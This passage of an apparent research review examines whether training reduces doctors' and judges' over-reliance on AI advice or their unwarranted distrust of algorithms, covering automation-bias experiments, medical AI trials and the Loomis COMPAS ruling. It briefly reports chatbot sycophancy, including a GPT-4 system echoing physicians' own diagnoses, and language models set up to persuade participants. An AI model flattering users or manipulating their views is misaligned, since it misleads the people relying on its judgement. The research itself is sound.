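Some evidence suggests that a course could even widen the gap between these skills. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 6% of the ChatGPT group were using the chatbot before their lesson and 62% were using it two weeks after, and doctors who use a tool more also encounter more of its mistakes. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that the share of doctors who considered AI highly accurate nearly tripled after a course.

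Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases. Untrained doctors consult it in 300 cases out of 1,000 and accept 60% of the wrong answers they see, which makes 18 errors. If a course cuts that over-reliance to 40% but doctors then consult the tool in 600 cases, they accept 24 errors. Patients may still be better off, because the doctors also see twice as many right answers. But a study would miss the extra errors if it reported only the fall in over-reliance, and could miss that fall if it reported only average test scores.

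The missing trial would not be especially hard to run. Zhang and colleagues recruited their doctors in two weeks, paid each 100 yuan, and gave the comparison group a lesson of equal length on another subject. Qazi and colleagues had already written cases with planted errors and a marking scheme. Researchers could combine the two designs by teaching only half the doctors about AI, then giving everyone the same chatbot and the same mix of right and wrong advice.

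## Which kinds of teaching reduce over-reliance in other groups

Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained doctors on the same wrong advice, but researchers have made similar comparisons with students, members of the public and people operating simulated machinery. The oldest of these experiments come from aviation and process control, where psychologists distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

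Software that reads scans can lead radiologists to make two kinds of error. They may order a biopsy because the software marked a harmless spot, or overlook a tumour that it left unmarked. Teaching has affected the two errors differently, so a course that reduces one may not reduce the other.

### Telling people that the tool can err

The simplest lesson is a warning that the tool can make mistakes. In theory, a user who expects mistakes will check more of the tool's outputs and catch more errors. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested several versions of this lesson on simulated flight crews. The crews were 144 students working alone or in pairs, according to Skitka's full report to NASA, *Automation*.

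The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. An automated aid announced events that needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right, so they could catch every error by checking them.

All the students heard that the aid was quite reliable but could miss events or give wrong instructions. They then received one of three kinds of training:

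| What the crews learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check it | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check it, people tend to over-rely on such aids, and this leads to two kinds of error that they can avoid | 2.59 (43%) |

Learning about automation bias cut commission errors (following wrong automated advice) by about a third. Telling people to check had no clear effect on its own, and neither did adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag) averaged 1.85 out of 6, and none of the training changed them.

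Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests why a plain warning does so little. Students using the aid estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. Those who thought it made more errors followed fewer of these instructions, so doubt helped somewhat. Most of the students already knew that the aid could fail, but they lacked the habit of checking the gauges before pressing the button.

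Omission errors are probably harder to reduce through teaching because nothing prompts the user to check. A wrong instruction at least draws attention to the gauge it concerns, but to catch an event that the aid misses, a crew has to watch everything all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to save. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

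Skitka tested the students in the same session as the training and did not report how each group handled the aid's correct instructions, so the lesson may also have made them slower or more hesitant. Doubting the aid took little effort in this task because students could check its instructions by glancing at a gauge, but a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis usually has no equally quick way to check it.

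A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means training has no effect, but crews who knew about the bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

Warnings can also weaken a chatbot's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political topic with a language model set up to change their views. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in views by about 48%, a reduction of only roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants which side the model would argue for,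 in addition to the warning, made no detectable difference.

The warning barely changed participants' trust in generative AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected people without making them suspicious of AI in general. This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The model was always trying to persuade, so the experiments could not show whether people who had read the warning would also resist a chatbot that gave them accurate information. Political opinions also can't be marked right or wrong, so the researchers could not count how often participants accepted something wrong. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, when the warning was still fresh.

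### Letting people meet the tool's failures

A trainer can let people experience the tool's failures instead of describing them. A trainee who misses a fault because she trusted the tool, and then finds out, learns why checking is necessary. She may also learn what the tool's errors look like.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether training reduces over-reliance. They recruited 24 engineering students in Berlin and later excluded one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. They first learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail.

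For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it failed to report two faults out of ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how many faults they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally misdiagnosed one:

| Event during the test | Error rate after a warning only | Error rate after a warning and practice with missed faults |
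|---|---|---|
| Aid misses a fault for the first time | 80% | 18% |
| Aid misses a fault for the second time | 22% | 18% |
| Aid gives a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with failures greatly reduced omission errors, which Skitka's lessons had not changed. The advantage had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, apparently because students in the other group had learned from the first. Learning from a first mistake does little harm in a simulator, but a doctor who learned that way in a hospital would harm a patient.

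The same practice did not reduce commission errors. The students had learned that the alarm could stay silent when something was wrong, but they still trusted the diagnosis when the alarm sounded. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) with the opposite result. Trainees who met wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

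Checking was worthwhile but not always enough. On earlier faults, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading that proved it wrong. They either misread the evidence or gave the aid more weight. The physicians who gave up right answers after inspecting an AI's citations made a similar mistake.

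There is little evidence on how long the benefit lasts. In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulator and took a test a week later. Those who had practised with an aid that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it gave a wrong diagnosis, so the effect of the training seems to have been limited to one function of the aid. The groups' trust in the aid differed at the start of the test, but the differences disappeared as they used it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect later behaviour more strongly than correct recommendations do. If so, a few planted failures may have more effect than many hours without failures, and this kind of practice would take little time.

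None of this shows that practice with failures helps people tell right advice from wrong. The students who had encountered missed faults requested more information even when nothing was wrong, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. They were more vigilant in general, which takes time. Bahner and colleagues didn't report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis.

### Explaining how the tool works

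Teaching professionals how AI works could be more useful than teaching them to be vigilant, because it could help them recognize when a tool is likely to be wrong. For example, a doctor who knows that a scan-reading tool was trained almost entirely on scans of adults can expect it to do badly on children and rely on it for adults. She would then reject wrong outputs without rejecting many right ones.

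Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance*, studied how lessons in machine learning affect the way members of the public rely on machine-learning models. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, used a game to teach people how language models are built. The player acts as a language model in training, first predicting the next word in a sentence, then imitating good answers written by people, and finally choosing between pairs of answers to earn a reward. These steps correspond to the three main stages of training a chatbot. About half of the 274 American adults in the experiment played the game, and the others watched a video on the history of AI.

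Each participant then met one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no stated reason, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain "featured" ones. Participants who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. A reduction in odds can look larger than the change in the share of people persuaded. If half the comparison group had been persuaded, 42% lower odds would mean that about 37% of the players were. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a reduction in odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%.

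Players also scored higher on AI literacy (55.2 compared with 51.4, on a scale from 10 to 70). But participants rated their own knowledge and skills, so the scores may partly measure confidence. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

The results look more like general resistance than better judgement, because persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the honest request for a charity. Fan and colleagues point out that among the people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43 compared with $61). These averages don't establish that players could tell honest requests from malicious ones, because they leave out everyone who refused, and the game had already changed who refused. The experiment took place in one sitting.

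The game also included examples of manipulation and had players write persuasive messages. Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion with a few sentences on that subject, so these parts may have produced most of the game's effect. A fair test of the explanation would compare the full game with a version without persuasion.

Schoolchildren may benefit from practice in questioning a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop that improved how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It argues that pupils who can already ask good questions and evaluate explanations may not do so when the model gives a fluent, confident answer. It recommends teaching pupils to control how they use the model as well as teaching them facts about AI, and judging the teaching by their behaviour as well as their self-reports.

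### When a little knowledge makes people overconfident

A short course might teach people enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for this pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a national-security scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The survey also measured their knowledge of AI and their familiarity with it.

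People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate their understanding.

If learning about AI moves a person along this curve, a brief course could do harm. A doctor who avoids AI because she knows nothing about it might finish a five-hour licence course at the point where over-reliance is highest. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI and did not teach anyone. People who had picked up a little about AI may already have been enthusiasts, and a course focused on the tool's failures might affect people differently from casual reading about its successes.

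More extensive education may take people past the peak of over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which teaches AI and decision-making to all its students. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible. West Point selects its students, and only 45% of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets took part in May 2025, nearly two years after Horowitz and Kahn reported the public's results, and many people gained experience of chatbots in between.

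*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and the Dunning-Kruger effect, cites research by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) on people who solved reasoning problems with AI. The participants did better than people usually do without it, but they overestimated their scores, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that teaching causes overconfidence, but it does make a graduate's confidence a poor measure of whether a course worked.

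Overconfidence in one's own skill has the opposite effect, because it leads people to reject good advice. An experiment with 249 people found that those who overestimated their performance on a task tended to under-rely on AI. Something similar may have happened in a study of tutors by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), *AI Knows Best?*

Chen and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 novices to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise, in this sense, recognises something specific that the student did, such as persisting with a hard problem. Everyone first took a short lesson on the subject. GPT-4 then gave a verdict on most of the cases, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. Averaging the four displays that included a verdict gives these results:

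| | Trained tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
| Wrong AI verdicts accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Right AI verdicts rejected (calculated from the rows above) | 18% | 11% |

The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the novices did, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy was lower. To improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, people need to reject its wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which they reject its right ones. The tutors' ratio was about 1.7 and the novices' about 1.9, so the tutors were more suspicious but no better at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. A study that reported only over-reliance would have wrongly ranked the tutors above the novices and made their expertise look like an advantage.

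The tutors had little reason for suspicion in this task, since they did no better than the novices when working alone. GPT-4's wrong verdicts were also on difficult cases. Without AI, both groups misjudged just over half of such cases, so wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by about 18 percentage points and the novices' by 26.

### What a course built on this evidence would contain

The main teaching methods compare as follows:

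| Method | Effect on accepting wrong advice or being persuaded | Effect on missing what the tool failed to flag | Did people discriminate better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to check (Skitka) | No clear effect | None | Not reported |
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | Fell from 64% to 43% | None | Not reported |
| Warning about persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | Change in opinion roughly halved | Not tested | Could not be tested, because the AI always argued one side |
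| Practice with missed faults (Bahner and colleagues) | None | Fell from 80% to 18% at the first failure | Not reported |
| Game about how AI is trained (Fan and colleagues) | Odds of being persuaded fell by 42% | Not tested | Doubtful, because resistance to the honest appeal also rose |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that a course should combine several of them. The course could open with a short lesson on automation bias, because describing this bias to people worked better than only telling them to check. The lesson should cover both kinds of error, with examples from the trainees' own work.

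Most of the training time should go to practice with deliberately planted errors. A radiologist would read scans with the software she will use at work, including some with false marks and others with tumours that the software missed. She would need both, since practice with one kind of error does not seem to protect against the other. After each case, she would learn the right answer and which findings on the scan should have settled it. This feedback is for people who look at the evidence but still follow the wrong advice.

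The practice should also include correct outputs that look surprising, with feedback whenever the trainee rejects one. The experiments on warnings and failures did not teach people to avoid excessive suspicion, and a course built only from the tool's mistakes could easily make trainees too suspicious. Trainers should tell each trainee how often she accepted wrong outputs, how often she rejected correct ones, and what she would have scored by accepting every output. A doctor who scores lower than the tool would have reason to doubt her own judgement as well as the tool's outputs.

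Explanations of how AI works deserve less time unless they help people predict its errors. A doctor gains more from knowing which patients were missing from the training data than from knowing how a neural network adjusts its weights. For chatbots, one useful topic is sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. Koyuturk and colleagues developed a video lesson on sycophancy, with five strategies for writing prompts, in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026). A doctor might practise asking a chatbot for possible diagnoses before telling it which one she suspects, so that its answer doesn't just repeat her view.

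Judges would need different practice cases, since a single risk score rarely has a right answer to check against. A trainer could plant verifiable errors, such as a score calculated from another person's criminal record.

The course would also need follow-up, because almost all these experiments tested people within hours of teaching them. A hospital could test how long the effect lasts by adding a few errors to each trainee's practice cases after one, three and six months. If staff started the course at different times, the hospital could also compare trained doctors with those still waiting, and see whether the trained doctors accepted fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

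## Whether education reduces unwarranted distrust of algorithms

A course that makes doctors more suspicious of AI may prevent some mistakes and cause others, because suspicious doctors also reject good advice. Whether their distrust is misplaced depends on how well they would do without the tool. Suppose an AI tool reads scans correctly for 95% of adults and 70% of children, and a radiologist working alone is right for 85% of both. Her distrust is misplaced if she ignores the tool on an adult's scan, because she loses accuracy. She is probably right to ignore it on a child's scan, even if the tool is more accurate than she is on average across all her patients. The same test applies to a judge who overrides a risk score.

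### Why people abandon a better algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this kind of distrust its usual name. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted the class percentile each applicant had gone on to reach, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants practised on 15 applicants and saw the true results. Others saw the model's predictions beside the true results, both sets of predictions, or nothing. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

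People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who had also seen the human forecaster's predictions, although 83% of them across the five studies had seen the model do better. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither set of predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

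The model was not very good, with an average error of about 23 percentiles, compared with about 27 for the participants. If the true results were evenly spread, answering "50" every time would have given an average error of 25. Participants therefore had reason to be disappointed with the model, but not to prefer their own worse predictions. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, the model made only about half as much error as the participants, but seeing its predictions still discouraged people from using it.

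Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured how far people move towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

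The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. When Dietvorst and colleagues showed people no past predictions, those people also preferred the model or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm competes with. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing past performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Expertise also matters. Seventy American national-security professionals, who made forecasts for their work more often than the public did, gave little weight to advice from any source, and this hurt their accuracy.

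Doctors who use an AI tool are experts, compare its output with their own judgement, and eventually see it fail, all of which make aversion more likely. Yet the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues kept following a false AI label through 60 patients. One likely reason is that they never saw a clear error, and distrust may depend more on how easily users can see a tool's errors than on how often it makes them. Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer next to each prediction, whereas a patient's failure to recover does not prove that a label was wrong.

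Practice with planted errors made students more watchful in the simulator experiments, but it also shows trainees a model making mistakes, and seeing mistakes drove Dietvorst's participants away from a better model.

### What under-use costs in medicine

The best-known medical example used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

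The trial did not measure the cause of the gap, so it does not show that distrust was responsible. Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the chatbot. They may have dismissed its correct suggestions, clung to their first impressions or asked it poor questions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. A doctor who got a vague answer to a vague question would not have rejected the chatbot's advice. GPT-4 may also have done better alone because the researchers had refined the prompt they used for it. The marking scheme may have helped it too, since 12 of the 19 points for each case were for listing findings for and against the possible diagnoses, and a chatbot can write long lists quickly.

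A 2026 study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, recorded rejections directly. Clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, their first diagnosis differed from the AI's:

| | Cases | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted the AI's diagnosis | 395 | 379 (95.9%) |
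| Clinician rejected it | 104 | 33 (31.7%) |

Accepting the AI's advice turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in only 13 of the 499 disagreements. In another 71, clinicians rejected the advice and ended with a wrong diagnosis, but the AI may have been wrong in some of those cases too. If it was right in more than 33 of them, the clinicians would have done better to accept its diagnosis every time they disagreed. Professors of otology rejected it most often, in 26 of their disagreements (34%), and were right in 11 of those cases.

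These clinicians were looking at images for a study, whereas *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who treat patients there after a three-year diploma, used an electronic record with or without a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant read what the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The researchers randomised 103 officers, who saw about 9,700 patients.

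A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red signal. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases of full acceptance, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all in at least 521 of them. This looks like large-scale under-reliance, though officers in the room may have had reasons they did not write down.

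The harm to patients is much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the assistant, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Because it compared officers with and without the assistant, it also cannot show how many failures the officers would have prevented by following the advice more often.

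### When doctors do change their minds

In some settings, doctors do change their decisions after getting help from AI. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest symptoms. The physicians answered four questions about the patient, received help from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor.

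Much of the gain came from one question about where to send the patient, which only 12% of the physicians answered correctly at first. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers described to it a subtle change on the heart tracing that the physicians had to spot for themselves. The study shows that physicians will take advice from a chatbot, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice, because the researchers did not deliberately include any.

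In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of treatment decisions with 92 physicians, access to a language model also improved physicians' scores, but those with access did no better than the model alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how physicians and AI work together. Their 70 physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some saw its opinion before giving their own, and others answered first. The system then set out where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The cases and the marking scheme were the same as in the 2024 trial:

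| | 2024 trial (median scores) | Everett and colleagues (average scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

The physicians with AI scored close to the AI alone, and the difference could have been due to chance. They received a short demonstration and a reminder that the system could be wrong, but no course. This suggests that much of the loss in the 2024 trial came from how physicians used the chatbot, which a better interface can partly fix. The comparison is loose, however, because 39% of the physicians in the newer trial already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the older one.

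Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion, but fell in 8%. The AI also tended to repeat the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is partly relying on her own earlier opinion.

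After the session, 99% of the physicians were open to using AI for complex cases, up from 91%. Their greater openness was probably warranted, since the AI had outscored unaided physicians on these cases. But the volunteers were already keen on AI, so their reaction is weak evidence of how doctors who distrust it would respond.

### Explanations and AI literacy

The most direct evidence that teaching can reduce distrust comes from experiments on the public. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people. In one, participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin for cancer, tried to write down the steps, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, because they found doctors' decisions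 harder to explain than they had expected.

Two further experiments, reported in a poster by Cadario (2020), tested a short lesson. Some participants saw a picture explaining how a doctor or an algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One picture showed that the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with collections of harmless and cancerous moles. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to use the algorithm was 5.31 with the lesson and 4.61 without it in one experiment, and 5.49 and 4.66 in the other. Willingness to use a doctor did not fall. The study also included Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. The click rate was 6.36% for an advertisement that mentioned that the algorithm checks a mole's shape, size and colour, and 3.29% for one that did not.

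Neither the picture nor the advertisements showed how often the algorithm was right, so the same lesson would presumably have made a bad algorithm more popular too. Explaining individual recommendations carries a similar risk. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported on research in which primary care physicians and members of the public judged images of skin lesions. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction appeared to do more harm than good.

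*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) seems to be evidence against the idea that education reduces distrust of algorithms. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to use a chatbot for written assignments. Students who knew less were more willing. A student with ten more correct answers gave a rating about half a point lower on average. The same pattern appeared in several online samples and in a comparison of 27 countries. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents had predicted the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

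People with low AI literacy considered AI less capable and feared its effects more, but they were also more likely to find it magical, and this awe seemed to explain their interest in it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that selling AI as magic could lead consumers to overestimate it.

The studies by Cadario and colleagues and by Tully and colleagues differ too much to be read as opposite findings about whether education builds or destroys trust. Cadario and colleagues gave randomly chosen people a lesson and measured its effect, while Tully and colleagues compared people who already differed in what they knew, and such people differ in many other ways. The two teams also measured different kinds of understanding. Cadario and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood one algorithm, whereas Tully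 and colleagues tested people's factual knowledge of AI in general.

In their last study, Tully and colleagues found that the pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, with people who knew more about AI being more willing to use it. Sorting moles by appearance and calculating a risk score are arguably tasks of this kind, but comforting a patient is not. So even if knowledge does cause these differences, a course on AI might make doctors more willing to use a scan reader but less willing to use a chatbot that comforts patients.

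Experience may affect trust differently from knowledge. In *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?*, Pearson describes a study by Chen and Cui in which people who claimed to know a lot about AI tended to distrust medical AI, while those who used AI frequently distrusted it less. Chen and Cui suspect that some of the claimed knowledge was overconfidence.

None of this research measured whether the trust people gained or lost was deserved. Someone who becomes more willing to use a skin cancer app ends up better or worse off depending on whether it is more accurate than the doctor she would otherwise see. The participants were also mostly consumers deciding whether to use AI at all, whereas a doctor has to decide whether to believe a particular output.

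### Whether one course can reduce both errors

General warnings about an AI tool tend to reduce overreliance but increase unwarranted distrust, and general reassurance tends to do the opposite. A course can therefore reduce both errors only if it teaches doctors when to trust the tool and when to trust themselves.

The scan reader described above shows how much this could achieve. Suppose that the radiologist reads scans of 800 adults and 200 children:

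| What she does | Right for adults | Right for children | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Always follows the tool | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| Follows the tool for adults and her own judgement for children | 760 | 170 | 930 |

To get 30 more cases right than the tool, she only has to know which patients it assesses more accurately than she does. She doesn't have to learn to recognise when an output is wrong.

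The course would therefore need two figures for each kind of case: how often the tool is right, and how often doctors like her are right without it. Developers may supply something like the first, but a hospital would probably have to collect the second itself, for example by asking doctors to read a sample of scans before they see the output. The figures should come from the hospital's own patients and the version of the tool in use. In the chest-pain study by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4's advice stayed much the same up to August 2023, but by May 2024 it sometimes responded to the same prompts by recommending a stress test within a few days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. A doctor taught in 2023 to trust its answer to that question would have been relying on out-of-date training.

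Trainees would also need help keeping errors in proportion. A practice session may contain many more wrong outputs than a normal week, so trainers should tell doctors the real error rate. Seeing their own total errors beside the tool's would help too. Dietvorst's participants received feedback on one applicant at a time and had to keep track themselves of whether they or the model was ahead. A running total might have persuaded more of them to stay with the model, though the researchers did not test this.

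Doctors would not all need the same correction. The professors of otology rejected advice more often than the junior doctors. Khanna (2025) estimates in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that explanations help overconfident novices most, while competent physicians who judge their own uncertainty realistically lose most when the AI is wrong. A short test at the start of the course could show which error each doctor tends to make.

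Letting people adjust an algorithm's output may be an easier remedy for distrust than teaching. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. A hospital could let doctors adjust a tool's estimate within limits, but it would have to check that their changes didn't make the estimates worse.

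Nobody seems to have tested a course of this kind on doctors. Such a course would suit a tool with a narrow task, such as reading one type of scan, because a hospital can measure the tool's accuracy for each group of patients. A chatbot will answer almost any medical question, and no hospital could reliably measure its accuracy on all of them. A course could give accuracy figures for a few common types of question, but doctors would still have to judge each answer to other questions on its merits.

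## How judges use risk scores, and what teaching judges changes

Most of the evidence on teaching comes from doctors, students and members of the public. Judges are a harder case, because there is rarely a right answer to check a risk score against, and a judge may have good legal reasons to depart from an accurate score. But American courts have used these scores long enough for economists to study how judges use them. The best-known ruling on the subject relied on a written warning, which is a very short form of teaching.

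### The Loomis case

In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A corrections officer gave the sentencing judge a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached, which rates a defendant from 1 to 10 on three kinds of risk. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

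Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so he could not challenge it, and because the score describes a group of similar people, not him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and had said it would have been the same without the score.

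The justices also set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The judge may consider the score in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not the deciding factor. These rules are hard to apply together because a judge choosing between probation and prison is largely asking whether the person can be supervised safely. A score that informs that judgment will also affect whether the person goes to prison.

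Finally, the court required every background report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company keeps secret how it calculates the score;
- the score can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
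- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Why a warning teaches so little

The Loomis case gives a reason to doubt that warnings work. Loomis's report already included a warning that risk scores "are not intended to determine" the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still argued that the score should help determine the sentence, and the judge cited it when ruling out probation.

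An unsigned Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), gives three reasons why the new warnings were unlikely to do better. The warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without saying how serious these are, so a judge cannot tell how much to discount the score. Judges also lack the information and training to work that out themselves. Finally, they are under pressure to use the tools, both from official bodies that endorse them and from anchoring, the tendency to shift one's own estimate towards an available number.

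The most serious problem is that a judge who learns that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin still does not know whether the true risk is higher or lower than the score implies. A more useful notice would state how many people in 100 with that score were later arrested in Wisconsin, but nobody could write it without a local study.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson acknowledged that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it works and got few answers. The court had also refused to let the company file a brief, which she called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". She wanted sentencing judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. That would have required judges to use the information in the warning, but the majority did not adopt her proposal.

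It is also hard to know whether the score affected Loomis's sentence. The judge said it had not, but people influenced by an anchor usually do not notice its effect. Researchers therefore have to compare many decisions made with and without a score, or with different scores.

### Virginia's judges and young defendants

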